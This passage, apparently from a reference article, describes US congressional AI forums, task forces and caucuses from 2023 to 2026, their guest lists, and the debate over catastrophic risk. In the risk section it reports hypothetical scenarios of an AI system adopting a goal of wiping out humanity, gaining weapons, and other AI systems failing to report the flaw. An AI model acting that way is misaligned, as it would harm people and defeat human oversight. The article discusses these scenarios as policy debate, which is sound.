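# Bipartisan AI forums, task forces and caucuses in the US Congress, and what policy groups gained from them

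## How Congress takes advice on AI outside its committees

Since 2023, members of both chambers of the US Congress have set up bipartisan forums and groups to take advice on artificial intelligence (AI) outside the committees that write legislation. The best known are the AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door meetings that four senators ran from September to December 2023, and the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, which worked through 2024. The forums led to a 31-page Senate policy roadmap in May 2024, and the task force published a longer report that December. Caucuses, which are voluntary groups of members with a shared interest, have run alongside these efforts, and House members launched one on AI safety in November 2026.

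All these bodies call on outside experts. Some come from policy groups, meaning think tanks, advocacy organisations, research institutes and trade bodies that try to shape public policy. What such a group can gain from a seat depends first on what the forum, task force or caucus can do, and congressional procedure determines that.

### How a bill moves

After a member of either chamber introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee of jurisdiction, the standing committee with formal power over bills on that subject. Most bills stop there. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) that committees receive far more bills than they can pursue. The committee's chair picks the ones that get attention.

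A bill the chair favours may get a hearing, where invited witnesses make short oral statements, submit longer written ones and answer members' questions. Hearings are optional. The markup matters more. It is a meeting, usually public, where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill, which means recommending it to the full chamber. The bill then needs floor time. House majority leaders largely control the House schedule, and most bills that reach the House floor go through a fast procedure that requires two thirds of those voting. In the Senate, the majority leader usually moves to take up a bill, and ending debate usually takes 60 votes. Both chambers have to pass identical text before it goes to the president.

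Those thresholds give members a practical reason to take advice across party lines. In 2023 Democrats held the Senate with 51 votes and Republicans held the House, so no AI bill could become law on one party's votes. A bill with sponsors from both parties may still not get a vote. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 to hold a vote on their AI bill.

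AI fits poorly into this system because a general law on it could touch consumer protection, copyright, export controls, elections and defence all at once. The Senate almost always sends a bill to a single committee, the one whose subject predominates in the text. The House can send a bill to several, but each may work only on its own portion. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said he needed help from the chairs of the commerce, homeland security, rules, intelligence and judiciary committees. The four senators behind the forums, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, said they took up the work partly because AI did not "neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee".

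### Three kinds of venue

Members have tried three kinds of body to get around this. People use "caucus", "working group" and "task force" loosely for the same broad class of informal member organisation, according to Eckman (2023), in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*. The formal differences between the three are slight, but it matters a good deal in practice who backs the body. The table compares the three with a standing committee.

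| Venue | Who creates it | Who belongs | Does it meet in public? | What it can produce | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership-run forum or working group | A party leader and chosen colleagues | The hosts, with invited experts; other members may attend | The hosts decide; the Insight Forums were closed | Discussion, and a policy document in the hosts' names | When the hosts stop |
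| Task force | The leaders of a chamber | Members whom the leaders appoint | The chair decides | A report with recommendations | With its report, or with the two-year Congress |
| Caucus | Any interested members | Volunteers | The members decide | Briefings, endorsements, public statements | House caucuses must register again in each Congress; the Senate keeps no register |
| Standing committee | The chamber, under its rules | Both parties, roughly in proportion to their seats | Usually, for hearings and markups | Bills that it reports to the chamber | Permanent |

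None of the first three can advance a bill. The chamber doesn't refer bills to them, they don't hold markups, and they aren't entitled to floor time. A member who likes an idea from a forum has to introduce it as a bill and then persuade a committee chair to take it up, as with any other bill.

Of these groups, the House task force had the closest ties to the committees. Speaker Johnson's office (2024) announced that the Republican and Democratic leaders had each appointed twelve members to represent the key committees of jurisdiction, so some of the members hearing the advice would later take part in markups. But the task force would not write legislation, GZERO Media reported at the launch in *House launches bipartisan AI task force*. Claims Journal reported in *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) that members met more than 100 experts and called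 the result a "blueprint for future actions". It ran to 253 pages and 89 recommendations, according to Iyer and Hendrix (2024) in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. Any recommendation that called for a new law still needed a member to sponsor a bill and a committee to consider it.

A forum run by the majority leader has a different advantage because the leader himself can move to bring a bill to the floor. He still needs the votes, and normally a committee that has done the drafting. In February 2024, two months after the last Insight Forum, Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024) reported that AI legislation had stalled "despite numerous high-level forums".

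Caucuses have the fewest resources of the three. A registered House caucus gets no office space or budget, and it may not accept money, goods or services from private organisations. Members lend it some of their own staff's time. Eckman counted 5 informal member organisations in Congress in 1971–72 and 820 in 2021–22, and some observers argue that caucuses have lost their significance because there are so many. They are useful because they are open to anyone, and most useful on subjects where committee jurisdiction is unclear or fragmented. According to Representative Whitesides's office, the founders of the AI safety caucus promised members outside the committees of jurisdiction a way into the legislative process (*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026).

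A party can also take advice on its own. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that by June 2026 House Democrats had their own panel looking at AI policies to pursue if they won the midterm elections. Such a panel does not have to negotiate its text with the other party, but a group that advises it earns no credit with that party.

Several senators now want a body with more formal standing than any of these. Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, called for such a committee in September 2026. A chamber sets up a select committee by resolution for a particular subject, and the resolution determines whether the committee may report bills. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter proposing the same idea to the two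 candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Hickenlooper wanted the committee to have "power and resources" but to complement the existing committees, and he left open whether it would handle legislation. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee, which would include the House as well, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) noted that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to proceed.

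### What policy groups and members want from each other

Even if these venues cannot move a bill, one reason for a policy group to spend time on them is to get an early hearing for its proposals. Janet Murguía, president of the Latino civil rights organisation UnidosUS, told Axios before the first Insight Forum that "too often, our perspective is brought in after something's been developed, designed or written". Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, went further and asked for workers to come in as "full partners".

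The four hosts invited relevant Senate staff to the forums along with every senator. Axios expected any substantive work to happen in the committees, among the staff of key lawmakers, so a group with draft bill text may gain more from meeting an aide who will later work on a markup than from meeting the senator in the chair.

An invitation from two Democrats and two Republicans also helps a group present itself as acceptable to both parties, which members value. Schumer launched his AI effort at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript from CSIS (2023), its chair, Thomas Pritzker, told the audience that Schumer had chosen CSIS because it was a bipartisan national security think tank.

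The members also want knowledge they lack. In his speech at CSIS, Schumer said that even experts were unsure which questions policymakers should be asking. Members hope that people who disagree will find some common ground in front of them, since a proposal that a company and its critics both accept is easier to pass. They also want a guest list they can defend. When critics said the first forum had too many technology executives, Schumer replied on the Senate floor that the group was balanced and pointed to the labour, civil rights and academic guests. A policy group that attends therefore lends the process some legitimacy, even if no one adopts its ideas.

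The exchange is narrower with caucuses. A House caucus cannot take money from a policy group, but it can invite people from the group to speak. The AI safety caucus plans to connect congressional offices with outside experts and hold briefings after serious AI incidents. Eckman notes the standing objection that caucuses may help certain special interests gain undue attention.

### How the Senate effort began

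Schumer first announced a push for AI legislation in April 2023, and observers expected it to span several committees, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Continues Push for AI Framework* (2023). After talks with more than 100 developers, executives, researchers and advocates, he presented his plan at CSIS on 21 June. Senate Democrats published the prepared text as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. The plan consisted of a list of priorities and a new process.

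The priorities were the SAFE Innovation Framework. Innovation came first, as the "north star", and the four letters stood for the conditions around it:

- Security meant keeping AI out of the hands of hostile states and criminals, and also protecting workers' livelihoods.
- Accountability covered such harms as tracking children, biased hiring and the use of artists' work without credit or payment.
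- Foundations meant democratic values, elections above all.
- Explainability meant that a user should be able to learn, in simple terms, why an AI system gave a particular answer. Schumer did not want to force companies to reveal their algorithms to achieve it.

The framework contained no draft rules. Its material on innovation was mostly questions, such as how much the federal government should spend and how to balance private AI systems against open ones.

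Schumer argued that hearings would not be enough. Senators at a hearing ask questions five minutes at a time, often on different issues, and Congress had little legislative history on AI. He said the technology would have changed by the time Congress acted in the usual way. He wanted experts to debate one another in one room, "doing years of work in a matter of months". At an event in New York that summer, he said that senators and their staff would "just listen", according to VentureBeat.

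The American Institute of Physics (AIP) wrote that the forums would supplement hearings, while VentureBeat described them as a replacement. Schumer's speech supports AIP's account, since he said that committees must remain the "key drivers" of AI policy. Axios (2023) reported that committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation, so the forums depended from the start on chairs who did not run them.

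Some policy groups objected to closed forums before the first one met. In June 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Schumer asking for public meetings and the release of briefing materials. In November 2026 two of the centre's leaders, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), argued in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that secrecy contributed to the failure of later AI bills, because neither press nor public understood the proposals or the need to act. That claim is hard to test, since Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and bills often fail after public hearings too. Their complaint about the lack of a full record is better supported. The hosts published a list of attendees with links to their written statements, but the Senate released no comprehensive account of what people said in the room.

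Schumer, a Democrat from New York, chose three senators to lead the effort with him: fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. He said that AI had to stay out of the usual partisan fights. The four senators held three briefings for their colleagues over the summer, the last of which was the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. They opened the forums in September.

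Schumer's provisional list of topics included "guarding against doomsday scenarios", one of several phrases for catastrophic risk. This is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, either because someone misuses it, for example to build a biological weapon, or because people lose control of it. The hosts eventually listed the forum as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", the founders of the 2026 caucus wrote of "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems", and Hickenlooper warned of "a catastrophic incident". Catastrophic risk does not include biased hiring or copyright disputes, which the SAFE framework also covered.

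### Timeline, 2017 to December 2026

- 2017: House members found the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus.
- 2019: Senators Heinrich and Rob Portman found a Senate AI caucus.
- April 2023: Schumer announces his push for AI legislation.
- 21 June 2023: Schumer presents the SAFE Innovation Framework and names the other three hosts.
- 13 September 2023: The four hosts hold the first Insight Forum.
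- December 2023: The hosts hold the last of the nine forums.
- 20 February 2024: House leaders of both parties create the House task force.
- 15 May 2024: The four hosts publish their roadmap.
- 17 December 2024: The House task force publishes its report.
- 19 May 2025: President Trump signs the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones.
- 1 July 2025: Senators vote 99 to 1 to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
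- September 2026: Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their AI bill, and Luján calls for a select committee.
- November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers for the Congress that convenes in January 2027.
- 19 November 2026: Representatives Whitesides, Moran and Beyer launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.
- 19 November 2026: Hickenlooper proposes a select committee in his letter to Schumer and Van Hollen.
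- 23 November 2026: Van Hollen proposes a joint committee.
- 30 November 2026: Hickok and Rotenberg urge the next Senate leader to hold AI meetings in public.

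## Who was invited to the Senate AI Insight Forums

The four hosts, who made up the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, chose whom to invite. They wrote in their roadmap that they wanted each forum to include companies that build or use AI, suppliers of AI hardware and software, and people from academia and civil society, including think tanks and unions. They did not explain how they chose one think tank over another. Of the 174 seats they filled over nine meetings, companies and investors took 68 and policy groups took 66. The policy groups range from a film industry lobby to civil rights organisations, and very few work mainly on catastrophic risk.

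### How a forum ran

Schumer's office released guests' names in advance, giving Axios (2023) the list for the second forum eleven days before the meeting. Guests also submitted written statements, which the office posted online in batches such as *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The roadmap's appendix links to a statement for 140 of the 143 seats at the last eight forums, but to none for the first forum.

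The hosts moderated the closed sessions, and the first, on 13 September 2023, was the longest and most formal. Axios reported beforehand that it would last at least six hours, split between morning and afternoon. Each guest got three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). Senator John Hickenlooper said there were several such rounds (Washington Examiner, 2023, *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation after forum*). The hosts could question the guests, but the other senators could not ask questions or make remarks. The afternoon was for discussing regulatory questions such as licensing in more depth (Axios, 2023). Not every morning guest stayed for it, and Schumer asked those who left to have a high-ranking deputy present.

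Later forums were shorter and looser. The second took three hours. After that the hosts often held two in a day, and those on high-impact uses, privacy and AI risks each ran for about two hours. In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) to the forum on privacy and liability, Schumer said that he and Young would lead an hour on privacy, and Heinrich and Rounds an hour on liability. The forum on transparency and copyright was a single three-hour meeting because its topics overlapped so much. In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) to that forum, Schumer said he would begin each half with questions and then hand over to the other hosts.

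Neither of those schedules included a role for other senators. But the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* (2023) reported that experts at the two forums on 1 November answered questions from attendees, so the ban on questions may not have lasted beyond the first meeting.

The 16 guests at the two-hour forum on high-impact uses still had an average of only seven and a half minutes each, before subtracting the time senators spent speaking. One guest, the racial equity consultant Dominique Harrison, wanted to return to bias in lending but found no time to raise her hand again, she told Miller (2023) for *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record of the forums on the news site Tech Policy Press. A group with a detailed proposal therefore had to rely on its written statement to convey the details.

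Schumer ended each forum by listing points on which he thought the guests agreed, as he noted at the ninth in his *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023). He repeated these points to reporters and on the Senate floor. After the second forum, he told senators in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* that just about everybody in the room saw $32 billion of non-defence AI spending as a minimum. Months later, the roadmap's appendix summarised each forum in one paragraph. These summaries attribute views to "participants", not named guests, so a policy group can only use its own statement to show what it told the senators.

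### The nine guest lists

The table below counts every entry in the appendix. Professional bodies and civil rights organisations count as policy groups here, but unions do not. A number in brackets means a group had more than one seat at that forum.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Participants | Policy groups present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 | Aerospace Industries Association; Center for Humane Technology (2); Humane Intelligence; Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; Motion Picture Association (2); Special Competitive Studies Project (2); UnidosUS (2) |
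| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Center for American Progress; Center for Democracy and Technology; EleutherAI; Future of Life Institute; NAACP; SeedAI; Special Competitive Studies Project |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | American Enterprise Institute; Center for American Progress; Information Technology and Innovation Foundation |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Brookings Institution; Information Technology Industry Council; National Fair Housing Alliance; Urban League |
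| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Anti-Defamation League; Brennan Center for Justice; Brookings Institution; Cato Institute; Heritage Foundation; Hoover Institution; Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law; National Association of State Election Directors; National Coalition on Black Civic Participation; TechFreedom |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | AI for the People; American Association for Justice; American Psychological Association; Center for Data Innovation; Center for Democracy and Technology; Color of Change; Common Sense Media; Consumer Technology Association; Legal Priorities Project; Mozilla; Public Knowledge |
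| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | Allen Institute for AI; Brookings Institution; Foundation for American Innovation; Motion Picture Association; National Association of Broadcasters; News Media Alliance; OpenMined |
| 8 | 6 December | AI risks | 17 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Data & Society; Fidutam; Information Technology and Innovation Foundation; Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
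| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | Aerospace Industries Association; American Civil Liberties Union; Brennan Center for Justice; Center for a New American Security (2); Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Center for Strategic and International Studies; Special Competitive Studies Project |

The 174 entries represent 169 people, because five attended twice: Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute.

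Other published totals are lower. Miller gives 108 attendees after six forums and 127 after seven, but the appendix adds up to 117 and 136. The gap of nine comes entirely from the first forum, where she and Michigan Public (2023) counted 22 guests and the appendix lists 31. Exactly nine of the 31 came from the same organisation as a more prominent guest. For example, Nick Clegg and Mark Zuckerberg both came from Meta, and Brad Smith and Satya Nadella both came from Microsoft. These nine are probably the deputies Schumer had asked for. The same gap explains the total of 165 guests in *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023).

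### Who held the seats

Sorted by each guest's main affiliation, the seats divide as follows.

| Kind of organisation | First forum | Later eight forums | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 16 | 52 | 68 |
| Think tanks, research institutes and advocacy groups | 5 | 38 | 43 |
| Universities | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Unions | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Trade and professional bodies | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Civil rights groups | 3 | 8 | 11 |
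| Serving and former officials, and one author | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 31 | 143 | 174 |

A few of these classifications are judgement calls, and changing any one of them would change a total by one. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, belonged to both the Institute for Advanced Study and the Center for American Progress, and counts here with the think tanks. SeedAI, a non-profit that Axios described as a company, also counts with the think tanks. The musician Rick Beato counts as a company because he came as the owner of a recording studio.

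Among policy groups, the Special Competitive Studies Project did best, with four seats. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded this think tank and chairs it. He and Bajraktari, its chief executive, filled all four seats between them, at the inaugural, innovation and national security forums. Three groups had three seats each:

- The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, sent its president to the workforce forum and an analyst to the one on AI risks. The head of its Center for Data Innovation attended the forum on privacy and liability.
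- The Brookings Institution had a different scholar at each of three forums, if Harrison counts as one of them. The appendix lists her under Brookings, but Miller's guest list has her at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies.
- The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, sent two people to the first forum and one to the forum on copyright.

Groups that worry about extreme risk from AI had a much smaller presence. The Future of Life Institute, whose president Max Tegmark had helped write an open letter that year calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, had one seat. So did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how people might lose control of advanced AI, and the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on AI risk and the social harms of technology, had two,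 both at the first forum. Together, these four groups had five seats. Microsoft employees also had five, and the company's former chief executive, Bill Gates, had one.

The hosts also invited these groups to forums on different subjects. Tegmark spoke at the forum on innovation, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project spoke at the one on privacy and liability. Of the four groups, only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attended the forum on AI risks, where participants discussed catastrophe. Others who shared this concern also attended. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI scientists who had signed the pause letter, came from universities, so a count of policy groups leaves them out.

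Seats are a rough measure of access. The count for the first forum includes probable deputies, and without them the Special Competitive Studies Project would have three seats overall and the Center for Humane Technology one. Seat counts also miss indirect representation. TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, was not on any list, but three of its member companies attended the workforce forum. Guests did not get equal time either. At the national security forum, for example, Schumer put the first few questions to Schmidt. Whether this access led to influence has to be judged from what the hosts later wrote.

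### How many senators came

Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that more than 60 senators attended the first forum and that such events do not usually draw so many. Miller reported more than 65.

Attendance fell quickly after that. Guests told VentureBeat that about 20 senators and 60 staff attended at least part of the second forum. On 1 November the Senate was voting on amendments to a spending package, and the audience was mostly staff. Jason Oxman, who heads the Information Technology Industry Council, estimated that the four hosts and about ten other senators came to the afternoon forum at some point. For the remaining dates, Miller listed the senators who attended at least part of a forum. Besides the hosts, she listed 11 for the two forums on 8 November and five for the one on 29 November. For 6 December, she listed two at the forum on AI risks and five at the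 one on national security.

Lazzaro's lists may be incomplete, since the forums were closed and she had to compile them from outside. Mike Capps, co-founder of the AI company Howso and a guest on 29 November, told her that many senators dropped in and out just to listen. Still, the lists suggest a lopsided audience. From 8 November on, the only Republican listed apart from Rounds and Young is Bill Cassidy, at the last forum. A policy group that hoped to win over Republicans would have reached few of them in person at the forums after October.

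A forum could also reach committee chairs and staff. Schumer had asked five committee chairs for help. Four of them (Maria Cantwell of commerce, Amy Klobuchar of rules, Dick Durbin of judiciary and Mark Warner of intelligence) attended on 8 November, and the fifth, Gary Peters of homeland security, had been at the first forum. Cantwell told Axios that the first forum was speeding up her committee's work because it gathered so much input at once. Staff, who do much of the drafting for committees, kept coming after most senators had stopped. Capps saw around 80 of them taking notes, more than VentureBeat's sources had reported in October.

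### The argument over closed doors

Communications Daily (2023) counted Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, among the most vocal critics of the forums' format. Warren attended the first forum and protested as she left. "I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions," she told Raw Story. She also objected that the hosts had shut out the press, and that senators who only listened learned nothing about their colleagues' positions. The last objection concerned the forums' purpose, since the hosts wanted a consensus among senators as well as among experts.

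Hawley did not attend the forum, which he called "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age", according to *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023). He wanted the executives to testify under oath at a hearing or, failing that, to speak in public. Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, thanked Schumer for organising the forum but said Congress should work in the open.

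The hosts kept the forums private mainly to encourage candour. They wrote in the roadmap that people with a stake in AI were "too often siloed from one another", and Schumer said he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation. He also defended the process by comparing it to the one that produced the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research.

Some attendees thought privacy had helped. Capps said the senators who came were there to learn, and nobody was looking for a partisan moment on television. John Cornyn, a senior Republican, valued the fact that competing executives had sat down together. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican who had skipped all three summer briefings, had expected little and left with a notebook full of terms new to her, including AI audits. These accounts show that the first forum was useful to some senators even under its strict rules,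 though they don't prove that a public meeting would have taught senators less.

The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, made a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. Closed meetings let lawmakers ask questions without fear of looking uninformed, but the first forum wasted that advantage. The fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* argued that prepared remarks from chief executives are of limited use for that purpose and asked for more dialogue at later meetings. The hosts moved in that direction. According to Miller, guests were speaking more freely by the fourth forum than witnesses can at a hearing.

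All nine forums were private, although Schumer had said after the first that some of the later ones would be public. Guests could publish their statements and describe their own part afterwards, and many did, but outsiders could not see how well the guests' arguments held up when others in the room challenged them.

### The argument over balance

Complaints about the guest list began before the first forum met. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, wanted the forums to include more organisations that represent Black, brown, disabled and queer people. More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer asking to be heard. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, described widespread scepticism about whose views the guests represented.

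In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer repeated his claim that the group was balanced. Companies held 16 of the 31 seats, and their chief executives drew nearly all the attention. But the presidents of the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers, the Writers Guild, UnidosUS and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights also attended, so Lazzaro goes too far in writing that the first forum consisted only of powerful technology executives.

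The hosts of the forum on high-impact uses drew criticism for inviting Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that critics accuse of using people's photographs without their consent. Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, compared the invitation to "inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety". Several people in the room told Miller that Ton-That got a notable amount of speaking time, partly because of the loose format. Ton-That described how Ukraine used the software to identify Russian soldiers, and a union representative replied that similar tools had been used to identify protesters. The Washington Examiner asked Schumer about the invitation and got no answer.

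Russell told Miller he was "a little surprised" that the hosts of the last day's discussion of extreme risk had invited people with a financial interest in denying that risk. Miller thought the national security forum that afternoon was perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Nine of its 21 guests came from companies, including the defence contractors Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI. Six more came from the aerospace trade body or from think tanks that specialise in security and technology. Miller counted only two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union.

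Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who took part, told Miller that technology firms largely pushed for reforms to make the Pentagon a better customer for their products. Karp told Axios that defence AI should get one per cent of the Pentagon's budget (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). Matthew Biggs, president of a union of professional and technical engineers, objected to calls for "big bets" on AI and asked for strict oversight of the money. The two civil liberties groups warned in their written statements against exempting security agencies from AI safeguards. Miller reported that the forum spent little time on the risks of buying more military AI.

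Guests who compared the forums thought the balance had improved. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, was unhappy with the first guest list but glad that later ones were more diverse. By the end, Capps said, "there were a lot of folks who do real work". Companies' share of the seats fell from 52 per cent at the first forum to 36 per cent over the next eight, but it varied from forum to forum. Companies had 3 of the 16 seats at the privacy and liability forum, and unions outnumbered them by five to four at the workforce forum. At the forum on high-impact uses, which Stoyanovich attended, companies again had half the seats.

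Several of the groups that criticised the process most openly do not appear on any of the nine lists. They include Fight for the Future, the AI Now Institute, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Encode Justice, both of which had asked Schumer in June for public meetings. It is not clear whether the hosts left them out because of their criticism or preferred others.

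## How the forums discussed catastrophic risk

The hosts devoted the eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, to catastrophic risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had tried to raise the subject six weeks earlier, during a discussion of innovation at the second forum. He wanted to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that can outthink people, but another speaker recommended leaving it out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

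Max Tegmark thought superintelligence could arrive within three years. He suggested that Congress borrow from its rules for biotechnology by creating an agency to set safety standards and requiring companies to prove, through audits and quantitative analysis, that their products were safe. He also gave the senators five policy recommendations in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). The hosts' published summary of the second forum covers topics including research funding, immigration and regulatory roadblocks, but not extreme risk.

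The other speaker may only have been thinking of the schedule, as Schumer had planned since June to hold a separate session on doomsday scenarios. But the separation meant fewer senators heard about the subject, because attendance had dropped by December. The only senators Miller listed besides the hosts were Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, both Democrats. However, more staff and guests came than usual.

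### The p(doom) question

The eighth forum had 17 participants. Seven came from companies and investment firms, five from policy groups, four from universities and one from a union body. Schumer divided the meeting into an hour on long-term risks, which he and Young would mostly lead, and an hour on solutions, which Rounds and Heinrich would lead.

In his prepared opening, Schumer said the goal was "not to cause panic" but to consider "what guardrails, if any" the country needed. He expected the group to discuss whether developers should release their models openly, and how advanced AI systems would interact as people supervised them less. He also raised artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and asked whether other countries would hold back if the United States did. He asked his guests to avoid the usual comparisons with fire,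 electricity and nuclear power, which several had already used in their written statements.

Schumer then departed from the prepared text and asked each participant to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for AGI in 30 seconds or less. P(doom) is AI researchers' slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. P(hope) is presumably the chance that things go well. One participant told Axios that the exercise was "kind of surreal," that answers varied widely, and that some people declined to give one. Schumer would not tell Axios his own number.

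Only a few answers are public. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put his p(doom) in the double digits. He saw little use in being more precise, and told Miller that the odds of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) and Russian roulette (about 17 per cent) were all unacceptable.

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), gave no number either. She said her range for AGI was about the same as for other hypothetical but unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. In her briefing for the forum, Omaar (2023) added that fears that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth were so persistent that CERN, which runs it, still answers them on its website. But she also wrote that research on AI safety was at an early stage. That makes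 the AI risk hard to dismiss as confidently as the black hole.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, rejected the question. He told Miller that doom was not a probability, because "we're actually deciding what's going to happen". His point matters because a single number combines how dangerous the technology is with how likely governments are to act. Bourgon (2023) treated the two separately in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. He called extinction the most likely outcome if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He also thought governments could prevent this by stopping developers from building such systems too early.

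In response to the discussion, Young told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

### Who said zero, and why

Russell told Miller that a number of people said their p(doom) was zero, and that they coincided "almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest in the matter. Nobody has published the full set of answers, so outsiders can only partly check his claim, using the guest list and written statements.

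Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, and Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, were the two of the seven participants from companies and investment firms who dismissed the idea of extinction in writing. Both fit Russell's pattern. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Aleksander Mądry, the head of preparedness at OpenAI, also had a great deal at stake, and both wrote that catastrophic risk needed serious attention. So a financial interest did not lead everyone to the same view. People's views could also influence their investments, because those who see no danger in AI are more likely to invest in it.

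The sceptics had arguments that deserve an answer whatever their interests. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, proposed breaking a catastrophe into steps, estimating the chance of each and multiplying them. For human extinction over the next 100 years, his example had three steps:

1. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
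2. Other leading systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for example with nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said some of its assumptions were debatable. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If each step had a 1 in 10 chance, it would be 1 in 1,000. The steps may also be linked. If one system goes wrong because of a flaw in the usual training methods, other systems trained the same way may share the flaw and fail to report the problem.

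Ng also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people overestimate the probability of a disaster they can picture, which is a fair objection to asking for a probability in 30 seconds. He added that he could not prove AI harmless, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth will not attract hostile aliens.

Russell thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He thought sceptics were entitled to dismiss the risk only if they already knew how to control such systems, and nobody in the room said they did. Senator Bernie Sanders chose speakers differently for a private Senate briefing on AI dangers in 2026. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Tegmark would speak, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Such a list avoids the conflict of interest that comes with guests who have a financial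 interest, but senators lose a chance to question the companies.

### What the participants proposed

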